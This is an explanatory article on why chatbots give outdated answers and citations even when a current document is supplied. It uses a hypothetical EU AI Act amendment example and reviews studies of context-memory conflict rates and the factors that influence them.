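# Outdated recall versus supplied documents: why chatbots give old answers and old citations when the current text is in front of them

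## What does it mean to answer from memory when the current text has been supplied?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting one fragment at a time. A fact in a chatbot's answer can come from the model's training or from text supplied with the question, such as a pasted document or web search results. These sources usually agree, but when facts change after training ends, a newer document can contradict what the model learned. Models sometimes give the old answer anyway, and they may cite the newer document for it even though that document contradicts it.

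### Weights and context

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Facts that recur in that text become encoded in the weights, so the model can reproduce them without a document. Research papers call this memorised knowledge "parametric knowledge", because the weights are the model's parameters. This knowledge stops at the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page on earlier Claude models, lists January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with a warning that the models may not have accurate information about anything later.

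Developers could in principle keep training a released model on new text. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, call this often impractical and potentially risky, because new data can damage what the model learned before (catastrophic forgetting). So a model generally keeps its cutoff until the company releases a successor, and its information becomes more outdated while people still use it.

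A model's cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. Pęzik and colleagues asked a large set of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for when the answers got sharply worse. For xAI's Grok-4, this happened in late 2024, close to the cutoff xAI had declared, but the model's own answer when asked for its cutoff was November 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse in two steps, in February 2023 and December 2024, possibly because later rounds of training covered recent events more thinly. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got worse after September 2023, though it gave its cutoff as September 2021. An earlier paper, *Dated Data* (2024), traced part of the inexactness to the training text, since a web crawl from a given month contains a lot of older material and imperfect removal of duplicates leaves several versions of the same page in the data.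 Anthropic's *Models overview* now refers to two dates for each model, a training-data cutoff and a cutoff for reliable knowledge.

A model may also give an outdated fact without warning that it could be out of date. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action, the model relied on outdated and less protective American thresholds. It did not mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, and it expressed no doubt about whether its knowledge was current. The researchers supplied no document in any of these tests. An answer given without a document is called a closed-book answer, and asking for one is the standard way to find out what a model has memorised.

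The other source is the context, which is everything the model receives when it answers, including the question, earlier turns of the conversation, pasted files and search results. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists room for 1,050,000 tokens (word fragments) in that model's context, which is plenty for a long statute. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search step fetches passages and places them in the context before the model answers. Many RAG systems also cite their sources. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes how the system marks each sentence with the passage it came from, and how the reader takes the marker as a promise about where the sentence originated.

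Let θ stand for the model's weights, q for the question and d for a supplied document. The closed-book answer, which the model gives without the document, is roughly the answer a with the highest probability P(a | q; θ). With the document in the context, the model answers from P(a | q, d; θ) instead. A context-memory conflict exists when the closed-book answer differs from the answer in d. In such a conflict, the model overrides the document if it still gives the closed-book answer with d in the context. Because the model needs its weights to read the document, θ appears in both expressions, and supplying d changes the input to the weights without switching them off.

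*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) follows a common division of knowledge conflicts into three types. In a context-memory conflict, the supplied text contradicts what the model memorised. In an intra-memory conflict, the model gives different answers from memory when the same question is reworded. In an inter-context conflict, the supplied passages contradict one another. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as one common cause of context-memory conflict, where the document is right and the model memorised a fact that has since changed.

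People build RAG systems largely to make up for a model's old or missing knowledge, which is a reason to prefer the supplied document. But a supplied page can be wrong or forged, and then a model does well to trust what it learned in training. In the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) identifies the question of when context should replace memory as a gap in the research. Augenstein also cautions against overestimating how often the two conflict. Studies indicate that models often ignore a document that conflicts with their memory, but such conflicts are rare in text that real searches return, and artificial test sets exaggerate their effect. The case for preferring the document is clearest when the model's answer is stale, meaning that it was once right but later events have superseded it.

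### An example: when do the high-risk duties begin?

This example is invented, but the law in it is real. In autumn 2026, a compliance officer pastes the EU AI Act, as amended that July, into a chatbot and asks when the duties for high-risk AI systems begin.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Some systems are high-risk under the Act because Annex III lists their use, such as remote biometric identification. Others are high-risk because they belong to products that the EU safety laws in Annex I already regulate. Article 113 sets the date when the rules for each group start to apply. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a page from the law firm's guide to the Act, reproduces the article's original wording. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act, replacing point (c) of Article 113 and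 moving both dates.

| | Article 113, original | Article 113, amended |
|---|---|---|
| General date of application | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026, under the general date | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two new dates. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment appeared in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

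The scenario is plausible. OpenAI lists 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, nearly three months before the new dates became law. Such a model's training data may well include news of the proposal, on which the EU's data protection bodies had given their opinion in January, so we would have to ask it closed-book first, without the pasted text, to find out what it has memorised. Suppose it answers August 2026, the date repeated in years of commentary on the Act. That answer would be in context-memory conflict with the officer's pasted text, which gives December 2027 and August 2028.

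### The right article with the old content

Suppose the chatbot replies that the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026, and cites Article 113. The article number is right because the amendment changed the content of Article 113 but not its number. A model can therefore produce the correct reference from memory as easily as the outdated date. An officer who checks only whether Article 113 deals with starting dates will miss the error.

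Even opening the article may not help much. The amended version, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets out in full, still contains the sentence "It shall apply from 2 August 2026", because the general date has not changed. The exception for high-risk systems comes a few lines later, so a hurried reader could miss it and take the general sentence as confirmation.

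For the same reason, the wrong answer does not prove that the model answered from memory. It may have read the pasted article and stopped at the general rule. A reply of 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products would be stronger evidence of memory, since the amendment removed that date from Article 113. But the date still appears elsewhere in the amended Act, for instance as a deadline for the Commission in the new Article 2(13), and the model could also produce it by mistakenly combining parts of the two new dates. Memory is a plausible explanation only if the error matches the model's closed-book answer, and even then a reading mistake may still be possible.

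Two properties of citations need separating here. A citation is correct if the passage it points to supports the claim. By that standard the reply fails: the pasted Article 113 does not support an August 2026 start for high-risk duties, although the original Article 113 did. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, ask for more. On their definition a citation is faithful only if three conditions hold:

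- the cited document is among those the model retrieved as context;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

The paper's example is a question about Germany's capital. A model answers Berlin and correctly cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. But nearly every model has memorised this fact, so it may have answered from memory and then attached a matching document, which would make the citation post-rationalised. The output would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the document.

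Suppose a later model, whose training data includes the July amendment, gives the officer the correct dates, December 2027 and August 2028, and cites Article 113. It may have read the dates in the pasted text, or it may have recalled them and would have given them with no text at all. If it recalled them, the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the dates didn't come from the text it cites. The answer is then right only because the law hasn't changed since training, and a model that keeps answering from memory will give a stale answer after the next amendment. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the documents it receives when that answer hasn't changed since training.

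### Four causes of a stale answer

The officer could have received the same outdated sentence, word for word, for four quite different reasons.

1. **No search took place.** The officer asks without pasting anything, the chatbot does not look anything up, and the answer comes from the weights because there is nothing else for it to come from.
2. **The search returned only an old document.** The chatbot finds a page with the original Article 113 and reports it accurately. Its citation may be both correct and faithful, to a text that is no longer the law.
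3. **Old and new versions were both in the context, and the model used the old one.** This is an inter-context conflict, and it turns on how the model judges which version is current.
4. **The current text was in the context, and the model gave the memorised answer regardless.**

Only in the last case does memory override a supplied document, and it differs from the others because retrieval has already succeeded. Forcing a search on every question would fix answers given without one. A fresher index would help where the search finds only old pages, and clear version dates would help where the old and new texts arrive together. None of these would help the officer whose pasted text was complete and current from the start.

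The categories can overlap. If a model has the old date in its weights and both versions of Article 113 in its context, memory may influence which version it uses. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool can fail either by not recognising that a question depends on the date or by retrieving incomplete results. These failures look much alike from the outside. Telling the causes apart requires a record of what was in the context when the model answered, which public reports of chatbot errors rarely include.

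### The Maduro test

An episode from January 2026 shows how easily people blame the wrong cause. On 3 January the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity, an AI search service, said that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question. Wired asked the AI critic Marcus for comment, and his article *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right.

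Wired called such errors expected behaviour, given the models' cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, disagreed. It had asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and the chatbot had searched the web and answered correctly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that if the cutoff were the constraint, the answer should have stayed wrong, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The change must therefore lie outside the weights, and the centre suspects the automated step that decides whether a question needs a search. Chatbots do not search for every question because searching costs money and takes time, and the companies do not disclose how they decide. The centre concluded that a company has sold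 a defective product if it advertises live search and then fails to use it on a plain question about the news.

The inference that the weights stayed the same is sound. The rest is likely but less certain. Marcus tried again only a couple of hours after reading of the failure, found it gone, and supposed that OpenAI had patched it. That fits a change to how the system decides whether to search, but also other repairs. Perplexity's case is even less clear. Its spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and, as Columbia Journalism Review explains it, had therefore used less computing power on it. Yet Perplexity's reply described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which could mean that it did search but retrieved only pages that were a few weeks old.

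Either way, nothing in the published accounts indicates that the model had a current news report in its context when it made the denial. If Wired had pasted one into the chat and received the same reply, neither the model's decision about whether to search nor the search results could have explained it.

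## How often do models override a supplied document?

Researchers test this by giving a model a text that contradicts its memorised answer, asking the question, and counting how often the model still gives the old answer. Wired did not run this kind of test. Published rates range from about 1% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers wrote the contradicting text, what else they put in the context and what they told the model to do, so a rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

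### Swapped names

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built the test that later studies still start from. They paired each question with a passage containing its answer, then used a program to replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, date or number of the same type. In their example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and in the altered passage the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model that uses the passage should answer Taiwan, but the model in the example answered Germany.

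Only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage counted. For these the researchers computed a memorisation ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer after the swap, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio ignores all other answers, which were common. If a model gives the original answer to 20% of the questions, the substitute to 48% and something else to 32%, its memorisation ratio is 20/68, or 29%. That is higher than the share of questions on which it repeated the old answer (20%) and lower than the share on which it failed to follow the passage (52%).

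The researchers mainly tested T5, an early text-generating model from Google, which they trained further on Natural Questions, a public collection of search questions. Its memorisation ratio was 29.5% on the questions it had trained on, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also appeared in the training set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. A model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

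Later papers often reduce these results to one number. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that seven models ignored the document about 47% of the time. Longpre and colleagues give no such average in their text, and an average would hide the most useful result, the gap between 29.5% and 1.5%. The answers T5 kept despite the document were mostly ones it had been trained on.

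Training also mattered. T5 was trained with one retrieved passage per question, which did not always contain the answer. Longpre and colleagues found that the worse these passages were, the more often the model later ignored a good one. When they trained it on passages that always contained the answer, the problem nearly vanished. The problem also grew with model size. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. We can't assume this trend holds for today's chatbots, which are far larger and trained quite differently.

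Some of the errors come from the altered passages themselves, which can mislead people as well as models. When the researchers graded a sample by hand, they marked the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

The number of passages also matters. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested a model that reads many retrieved passages at once. The memorisation ratio was 2 to 15% when they altered every passage, but the model tended to give the original answer when some passages still contained it.

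### Fluent counter-evidence

Replacing a name in a document can leave traces of the old answer. In an example from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a passage names London instead of Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States but includes the Washington Monument among the city's landmarks. ChatGPT still answered Washington. The paper examines whether models resist new information in general or only incoherent text.

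The researchers first asked each model a question without giving it any documents and had it write out the background to its answer. They then picked a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch to support it. They used an entailment model to check whether each passage supported its answer, and removed those that didn't. They also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since it had evidently not memorised those answers firmly. Finally, they showed the model the rival passage and had it choose between its memorised answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

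The models mostly followed these passages over their memorised answers. Jeripity Venkata quotes a compliance rate of about 96% from this work, which matches the result for ChatGPT but overstates compliance for the other models. When given two contradicting passages and no supporting one, ChatGPT kept its memorised answer in 3.7% of cases, GPT-4 in 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 in 15.8%.

Even these rates may overstate models' tendency to favor recall over a supplied document. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model kept its answer despite a single contradicting passage, and 34 of them involved an ambiguous passage, a leading question or a matter of common sense that no passage could credibly overturn.

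The comparison is good evidence that wording matters, because the researchers tested the same models with both swapped names and fluent passages. But wording does not explain the whole gap between the 2021 and 2023 results, because T5 had trained on many of the answers that the test contradicted, and ChatGPT had no comparable training.

The same paper found much lower compliance when the evidence was mixed. Given one passage supporting its memorised answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT gave the memorised answer in 42.7% of cases on PopQA, a set of questions about facts from the Wikidata database. GPT-4 gave its memorised answer about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects. Jeripity Venkata cites the paper for 96% compliance, while *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites it for memorisation ratios above 80%. The figures differ because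 the compliance tests supplied only evidence that contradicted the model, while the memorisation tests included some that agreed with it.

### Three situations, one false sentence

Jeripity Venkata tries to reconcile the earlier findings by separating three situations that they had mixed together.

- **Single-source updating.** The model receives one document and a question, and nothing brings its own answer into play. The coherence of the document should then matter most.
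- **Competitive integration.** The model's own answer also stands in the context, for instance because the model gave it earlier in the conversation. The outcome should then depend on how firmly training fixed the fact.
- **Task-appropriate selection.** The instruction tells the model which source to use, and this should outweigh everything else.

The experiment used 450 PopQA questions and five models. Each model first answered without a document. In the next run, a single false sentence came before the question, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. In another run, the model's first answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation, and the user then presented the false sentence and asked again. In a smaller experiment with 100 questions, the models were told either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge.

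The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
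| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

(For Llama and DeepSeek, the figures in the first column are averages over three equal groups of questions.)

Claude followed the lone false sentence, which came with no explanation or source, on 446 of the 450 questions. Gaps in its knowledge may partly explain this, since the five models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly without a supplied document. But Claude also followed the false sentence on 98.7% of the questions about the best-known subjects.

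Compliance fell to about 85% for Claude and GPT-5.5 once their own answer was in the conversation, but hardly changed for Gemini. DeepSeek's compliance fell to 53.4%. It gave its memorised answer only about a fifth of the time, and in a quarter of cases it gave neither answer, often by hedging. The models followed the document less often when the subject was better known, though this pattern was weak for Gemini.

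Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less often when it had really given the earlier answer. When the user only claimed that it had, by writing "You said" within a single message, it still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop in the two-turn version to the structure of the conversation alone. The structure probably explains most of it, but the two-turn prompt also contained the words "New source disagrees", which could have made the model less likely to follow that sentence.

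The order of events may therefore matter for the compliance officer asking about the EU AI Act. The model will probably be more likely to stick to "August 2026" if the officer asks about the high-risk duties, gets that date and only then pastes the amended Act than if the officer pastes the Act before asking.

The paper attributes the gap between swapped names and fluent passages to coherence, but its own experiment never varied coherence, so the side-by-side comparison by Xie and colleagues remains the better evidence. The paper also once gives GPT-5.5's compliance on well-known facts after an earlier answer as 94.6%, which is the figure for obscure facts, when its results show 71.0%. Neither problem affects the main result that the same models, given the same questions, can appear very compliant or fairly resistant depending on how the researcher sets up the conversation.

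### When the instruction names the source

Telling models to "use only the document" may not be enough, despite the uniform 100% for that instruction. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models much the same instruction and found that passages contradicting what the models had learned still hurt performance a lot.

The study began with questions for which existing datasets offered conflicting evidence, and kept those on which a model accepted one answer and rejected the other however the query was worded. It paired each question with several kinds of passage, including one that agreed with the model and one, taken from the original datasets, that plausibly contradicted it. In one example, the model answers that most people in the village of Kodimunai fish for a living, but according to the contradicting passage, many residents work in IT, medicine and engineering.

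A third kind of text contradicted the model with implausible claims. GPT-4o wrote these texts, with instructions to make them "as implausible as possible". The example it was given changed the year the US Navy adopted the Whitehead torpedo from 1892 to 1752, before the United States existed.

The models then worked on five tasks:

- copy the sentence that answers the question;
- answer from the document only;
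- answer from their own knowledge only, with the passage as a distraction;
- combine their own knowledge with the document and report both answers;
- answer from two passages that disagree, as a search-based system might have to.

Except for the copying task, these were four-option multiple-choice questions, partly because a model's own beliefs had biased its grading when it was used as a judge.

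On the document-only task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with it. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such gap among their models, but the scores they list for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, show a wider one. The table shows Qwen's percentage of correct answers, since its results cover every kind of passage.

| Passage given to Qwen2.5-14B | Document only | Own knowledge only |
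|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 87.4 | 76.7 |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 70.2 | 25.7 |
| Contradicts it plausibly and explains why | 85.5 | 4.1 |
| Contradicts it implausibly | 41.6 | 48.4 |

The 31-point gap for GPT-5.2 thus comes from text deliberately made implausible. Implausible passages lowered Qwen's score on the document-only task by 46 points, plausible ones by 17, and plausible ones with an explanation by only 2. The explanation also left Qwen barely able to give its own answer from memory when the task called for it.

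GPT-5.2 also had trouble ignoring a document. When the researchers told it to disregard the passage and use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. The plausible contradiction lowered its score by 55 points, more than the 31 points it lost by distrusting an implausible document.

A lost point on these tasks is not necessarily an override. The model may have chosen its memorised answer, but it may also have chosen one of the two other wrong options or misunderstood the passage. Contradiction hardly hurt the models on the copying task, and Qwen copied slightly better from implausible passages than from agreeing ones, so finding the right sentence was not the difficulty. The models lost points when they had to turn the passage into an answer.

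It is harder to explain why Sun and colleagues saw such losses when the models Jeripity Venkata tested followed the supplied text every time. Jeripity Venkata supplied one plain sentence, and the question nearly repeated its wording. Sun and colleagues supplied whole passages, asked for an explanation before the final choice, and included questions on which real sources disagree. Neither study ran both designs on the same model, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

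Results also conflict when models are told to use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time under this instruction, whereas GPT-5.2 did badly with a similar one. GPT-5.5 may have done better because its prompt warned that the document might contain errors, or because it is the later model.

### Why the rates don't add up to one number

These percentages can't be combined into one typical rate, because some count answers that match the document, others count answers that match memory, and the memorisation ratio leaves out answers that match neither. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* cites work by Wu and colleagues in which models replaced their own knowledge with the retrieved text roughly 60% of the time, but its own experiment used a different measure. It tested how much a contradicting set of linked facts lowered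 the F1 score, which combines how much of the correct answer a model gives with how little else it adds. The average loss was 0.068 compared with having no context, and two of the six models showed no loss. The paper rightly does not compare this result with the 60% figure.

Memory can also affect how a model uses a document without producing an override, and a test that counts only old answers would miss this effect. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in documents with fictitious ones and asked models questions about the contents. All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned less accurately with the fictitious names. On questions about time, five of them showed significant drops of between 4.4 and 15.6%. The models had no memorised answers about fictitious people, so familiar names had probably helped them reason about the original documents.

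### From false statements to a real amendment

Nearly all of these experiments use false statements. If a passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan, a model that answers "Germany" has ignored the passage but got the history right. This resistance is useful when the supplied page is forged.

With a genuine amendment, the document is right and the memorised answer is out of date. The model cannot confirm this from its weights if the amendment came after its training cutoff. It can only judge by how the text reads and where it seems to come from, and a real statute is credible on both counts. The amended AI Act is detailed and consistent with itself, and it contains nothing as implausible as a torpedo from 1752. The 31-point gap is therefore a poor guide to the officer's case, and the results with plausible passages are a better one.

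If Qwen's scores carry over to legal text, a notice explaining that the July amendment postponed the high-risk duties might make a model more likely to use the new dates than Article 113 alone would, since the article gives them without comment. It is far from certain that the scores do carry over, because they come from one fairly small open model answering general-knowledge questions.

Two features of the officer's document could push the override rate back up. First, the new date takes up a few words in a very long text, whereas Jeripity Venkata put the contradicting sentence right next to the question. Second, the old date still appears in the general rule of Article 113. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, Kortukov and colleagues tested models on real documents and found that they update their answers more reliably than artificial tests suggest, but are more likely to keep a wrong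 memorised answer if that answer appears anywhere in the context.

Models like Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 should rarely override a supplied document that is short, current and unambiguous. Overriding should be more common when the document is long, when it still contains the old answer somewhere, or when the model has already given the old answer. I am inferring this from the evidence rather than from a measured rate, but the direction is fairly clear.

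It is hard to judge whether the newest models do better, because no comparable rate seems to be available for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Companies publish related measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates, or makes things up, much less than Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a general hallucination score may not count it as an error when a model repeats an outdated date, since the model didn't invent the date.

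According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also measures "input hallucinations" with two sets of 500 prompts. One set calls for tools that the model doesn't have, and the other refers to attachments or other material that the user never supplied. A model passes if it admits that something is missing. The test does not cover what a model does with a document it has been given, such as the officer's attachment.

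## Which facts and which wordings make the old answer win?

Several studies have looked for features of a fact or a prompt that make a model more likely to answer from memory. The broadest repeats an experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023). In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, they gave models a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and counted how often each model gave the real city and how often the false one.

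The models gave the real capital more often for countries that their training text mentioned often. They were also less likely to adopt a false capital with a common name, so Beijing displaced the real answer less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, did. Larger models relied on memory more, though the largest model tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) reran the test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models came from two older families, Pythia and OpenAI's GPT-2, and two recent ones, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. They also added five other kinds of fact, including who wrote a book and who founded a company.

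### Model size

Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation between model size and reliance on memory was +0.53, where 0 means no relation and +1 means that ranking the models by size and by reliance on memory gives the same order.

Part of this correlation arises because small models haven't memorised some of the facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorised answer to give. All but the smallest models have memorised most capitals and official languages, and the correlation was weaker for those facts (+0.48 and +0.43) than for the other four kinds (about +0.8).

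Small models evidently followed the false sentence by just copying the city in it. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the sentence to say that the capital of Poland is *not* London, the smallest Pythia model still preferred London to Warsaw, and it preferred the negated answer in 97% of such prompts. For the largest Pythia model, the negation cut that share from 51% to 9%.

A large model won't necessarily keep an outdated date when it has an accurate document. In the capital-city test the memorised answer is right, so a model that keeps it despite the supplied sentence may simply have more accurate recall. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested models with accurate documents that corrected their mistakes, and found that size made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama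 2 kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases on average, and the 70-billion-parameter version in 2.0%. Augenstein reports that larger models are on average better at using context.

### How common the fact is

Fouilhé and colleagues used general word frequencies to estimate how common each country's name is in training data, since most companies don't publish that data. In 17 of the 31 models, reliance on memory clearly rose with the name's frequency. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a model answered with the real capital.

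| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most common tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9 | 74.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 5.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, before post-training | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4 | 9.3 |

The effect disappears in the larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3-14B is weak evidence against it, because with this wording the model almost never gave the real capital, so frequency could make little difference. The other two are better counterexamples because they gave the real capital fairly often, and at about the same rate for rare and common countries.

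Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that Qwen3, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as Pythia, may have learned facts about even rarely mentioned countries so well that frequency no longer matters. The second is that general word frequencies may be a poor guide to what Qwen3 trained on. If the first explanation is right, frequency should matter less for capitals in today's chatbots, but it could still matter for facts that few pages mention. Some effect remains in GPT-5.5, which followed a false sentence less often on well-known subjects once it had committed to an answer.

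### Post-training

Post-training, which teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions or reason step by step, made some models rely more on memory and others less. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, it raised the share by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version and lowered it by 5.0 in the reasoning version. Results for individual models and kinds of fact varied more. On book authors, post-training lowered the share by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 62 in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct.

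These figures may not carry over to normal use. Every model received the prompt as raw text, without the chat format used in post-training, and could write only ten tokens, too few for a reasoning model to reason. But the inconsistency is a good reason not to assume that a company's next model will handle documents as its last one did.

### The wording of the question

The largest effect came when Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence and varied only the words that led up to the answer. Qwen3-14B preferred the real capital in 0% of cases when asked a plain question, 71% when continuing the words "The capital of Poland is" (and likewise for other countries), and 95% when "Of course" came before those words. Qwen3-32B went from 2% to 95%. The change was much smaller in GPT-2, at 7 to 16 points.

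"Of course" usually introduces something everybody knows, and after a false sentence it can also sound like the start of a correction. That could explain the result, but it is a guess, and Fouilhé and colleagues leave open which features of language are responsible. Chatbot users rarely write the first words of the answer themselves, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. The finding is mainly another reason to measure with more than one wording, since Qwen3-14B looks wholly compliant if tested only with the plain question and highly resistant if tested only with "Of course".

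### The wording of the document

Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the context more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Before post-training, Qwen3-8B followed the passage 97% of the time, up from 39% with the single sentence. This supports the earlier finding that models follow coherent evidence more often than a bare substitution.

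Length alone does not have this effect. Fouilhé and colleagues also put a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. One Pythia model then followed the sentence 93% of the time instead of 29%, but the rate fell by 28 points for Qwen3-4B and by 39 points for the smallest Ministral-3 base model. A short stretch of irrelevant text is therefore enough to make some recent models less likely to follow a statement, which is a concern with a document as long as the officer's.

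Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested the phrasing of the statement itself. They wrote 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each, for example as an order ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), as someone else's belief or as a guess. They then asked each model two yes-or-no questions, one about the real fact and one about the false claim. A model had accepted the claim only if it denied the first and affirmed the second. Their measure is

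context-following rate = C / (C + M)

where C is the number of claims the model accepted and M the number on which it kept to the real fact. Like the memorisation ratio, it leaves out all other answers.

Across the 16 models they analysed, some phrasings ranked consistently higher than chance and others lower.

| Accepted more often | Accepted less often |
|---|---|
| Orders ("Remember that …") | Questions ("Isn't London …?") |
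| Formal language | Hedged claims ("might be") |
| Appeals to an authority | Reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes …") |
| Suppositions ("Suppose …") | Counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't …") |
| Language for children | |
| Emotional appeals | |

Some of this is just competent reading. A counterfactual supposes that London is the capital of France without asserting it, and a model may reasonably answer within that supposition. The preference for formal language and cited authorities is more relevant here, because a statute has both. If the result extends to true statements, which Du and colleagues did not test, a model should follow the pasted AI Act more readily than an officer's message that a colleague thinks the deadline has moved.

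Evidence from real web pages matches this only in part. Augenstein describes a study of claims and the pages retrieved to check them. Models used pages from fact-checking sites more, probably because these sites write assertively and to the point. Whether a page referred to external sources had little to do with whether a model used it. Citing an authority may therefore help a one-line claim more than it helps a full document.

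Du and colleagues also found that larger models in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families followed the context less, and that instruction-tuned models generally followed it less than base models. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruction-tuned version accepted the claims 18 points more often than its base version. Fouilhé and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for that model using another test, so its post-training probably did make it more receptive to context.

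### When the old answer is also on the page

Kortukov and colleagues tested a situation closer to the officer's than any of the experiments with false statements did. They asked models questions without documents and kept the questions that the models got wrong. They then removed cases in which a real document with the right answer did not contradict the model's answer, and supplied the document in the remaining cases. Across six sets of questions, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept their wrong answers in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in 3.5% of cases on average.

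The few failures occurred more often when the document also contained the model's wrong memorised answer. For example, one question asked who the main performer was at that year's Super Bowl halftime show. The model's answer from memory was Beyoncé, and the document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong memorised answer appeared in 5 to 28% of all documents, depending on the question set, but in 32 to 88% of those that failed to correct the model. When a document contained the wrong answer, the risk of failure rose by 4 to 11 points for Llama 2 7B and by 2 to 21 points for GPT-3.5.

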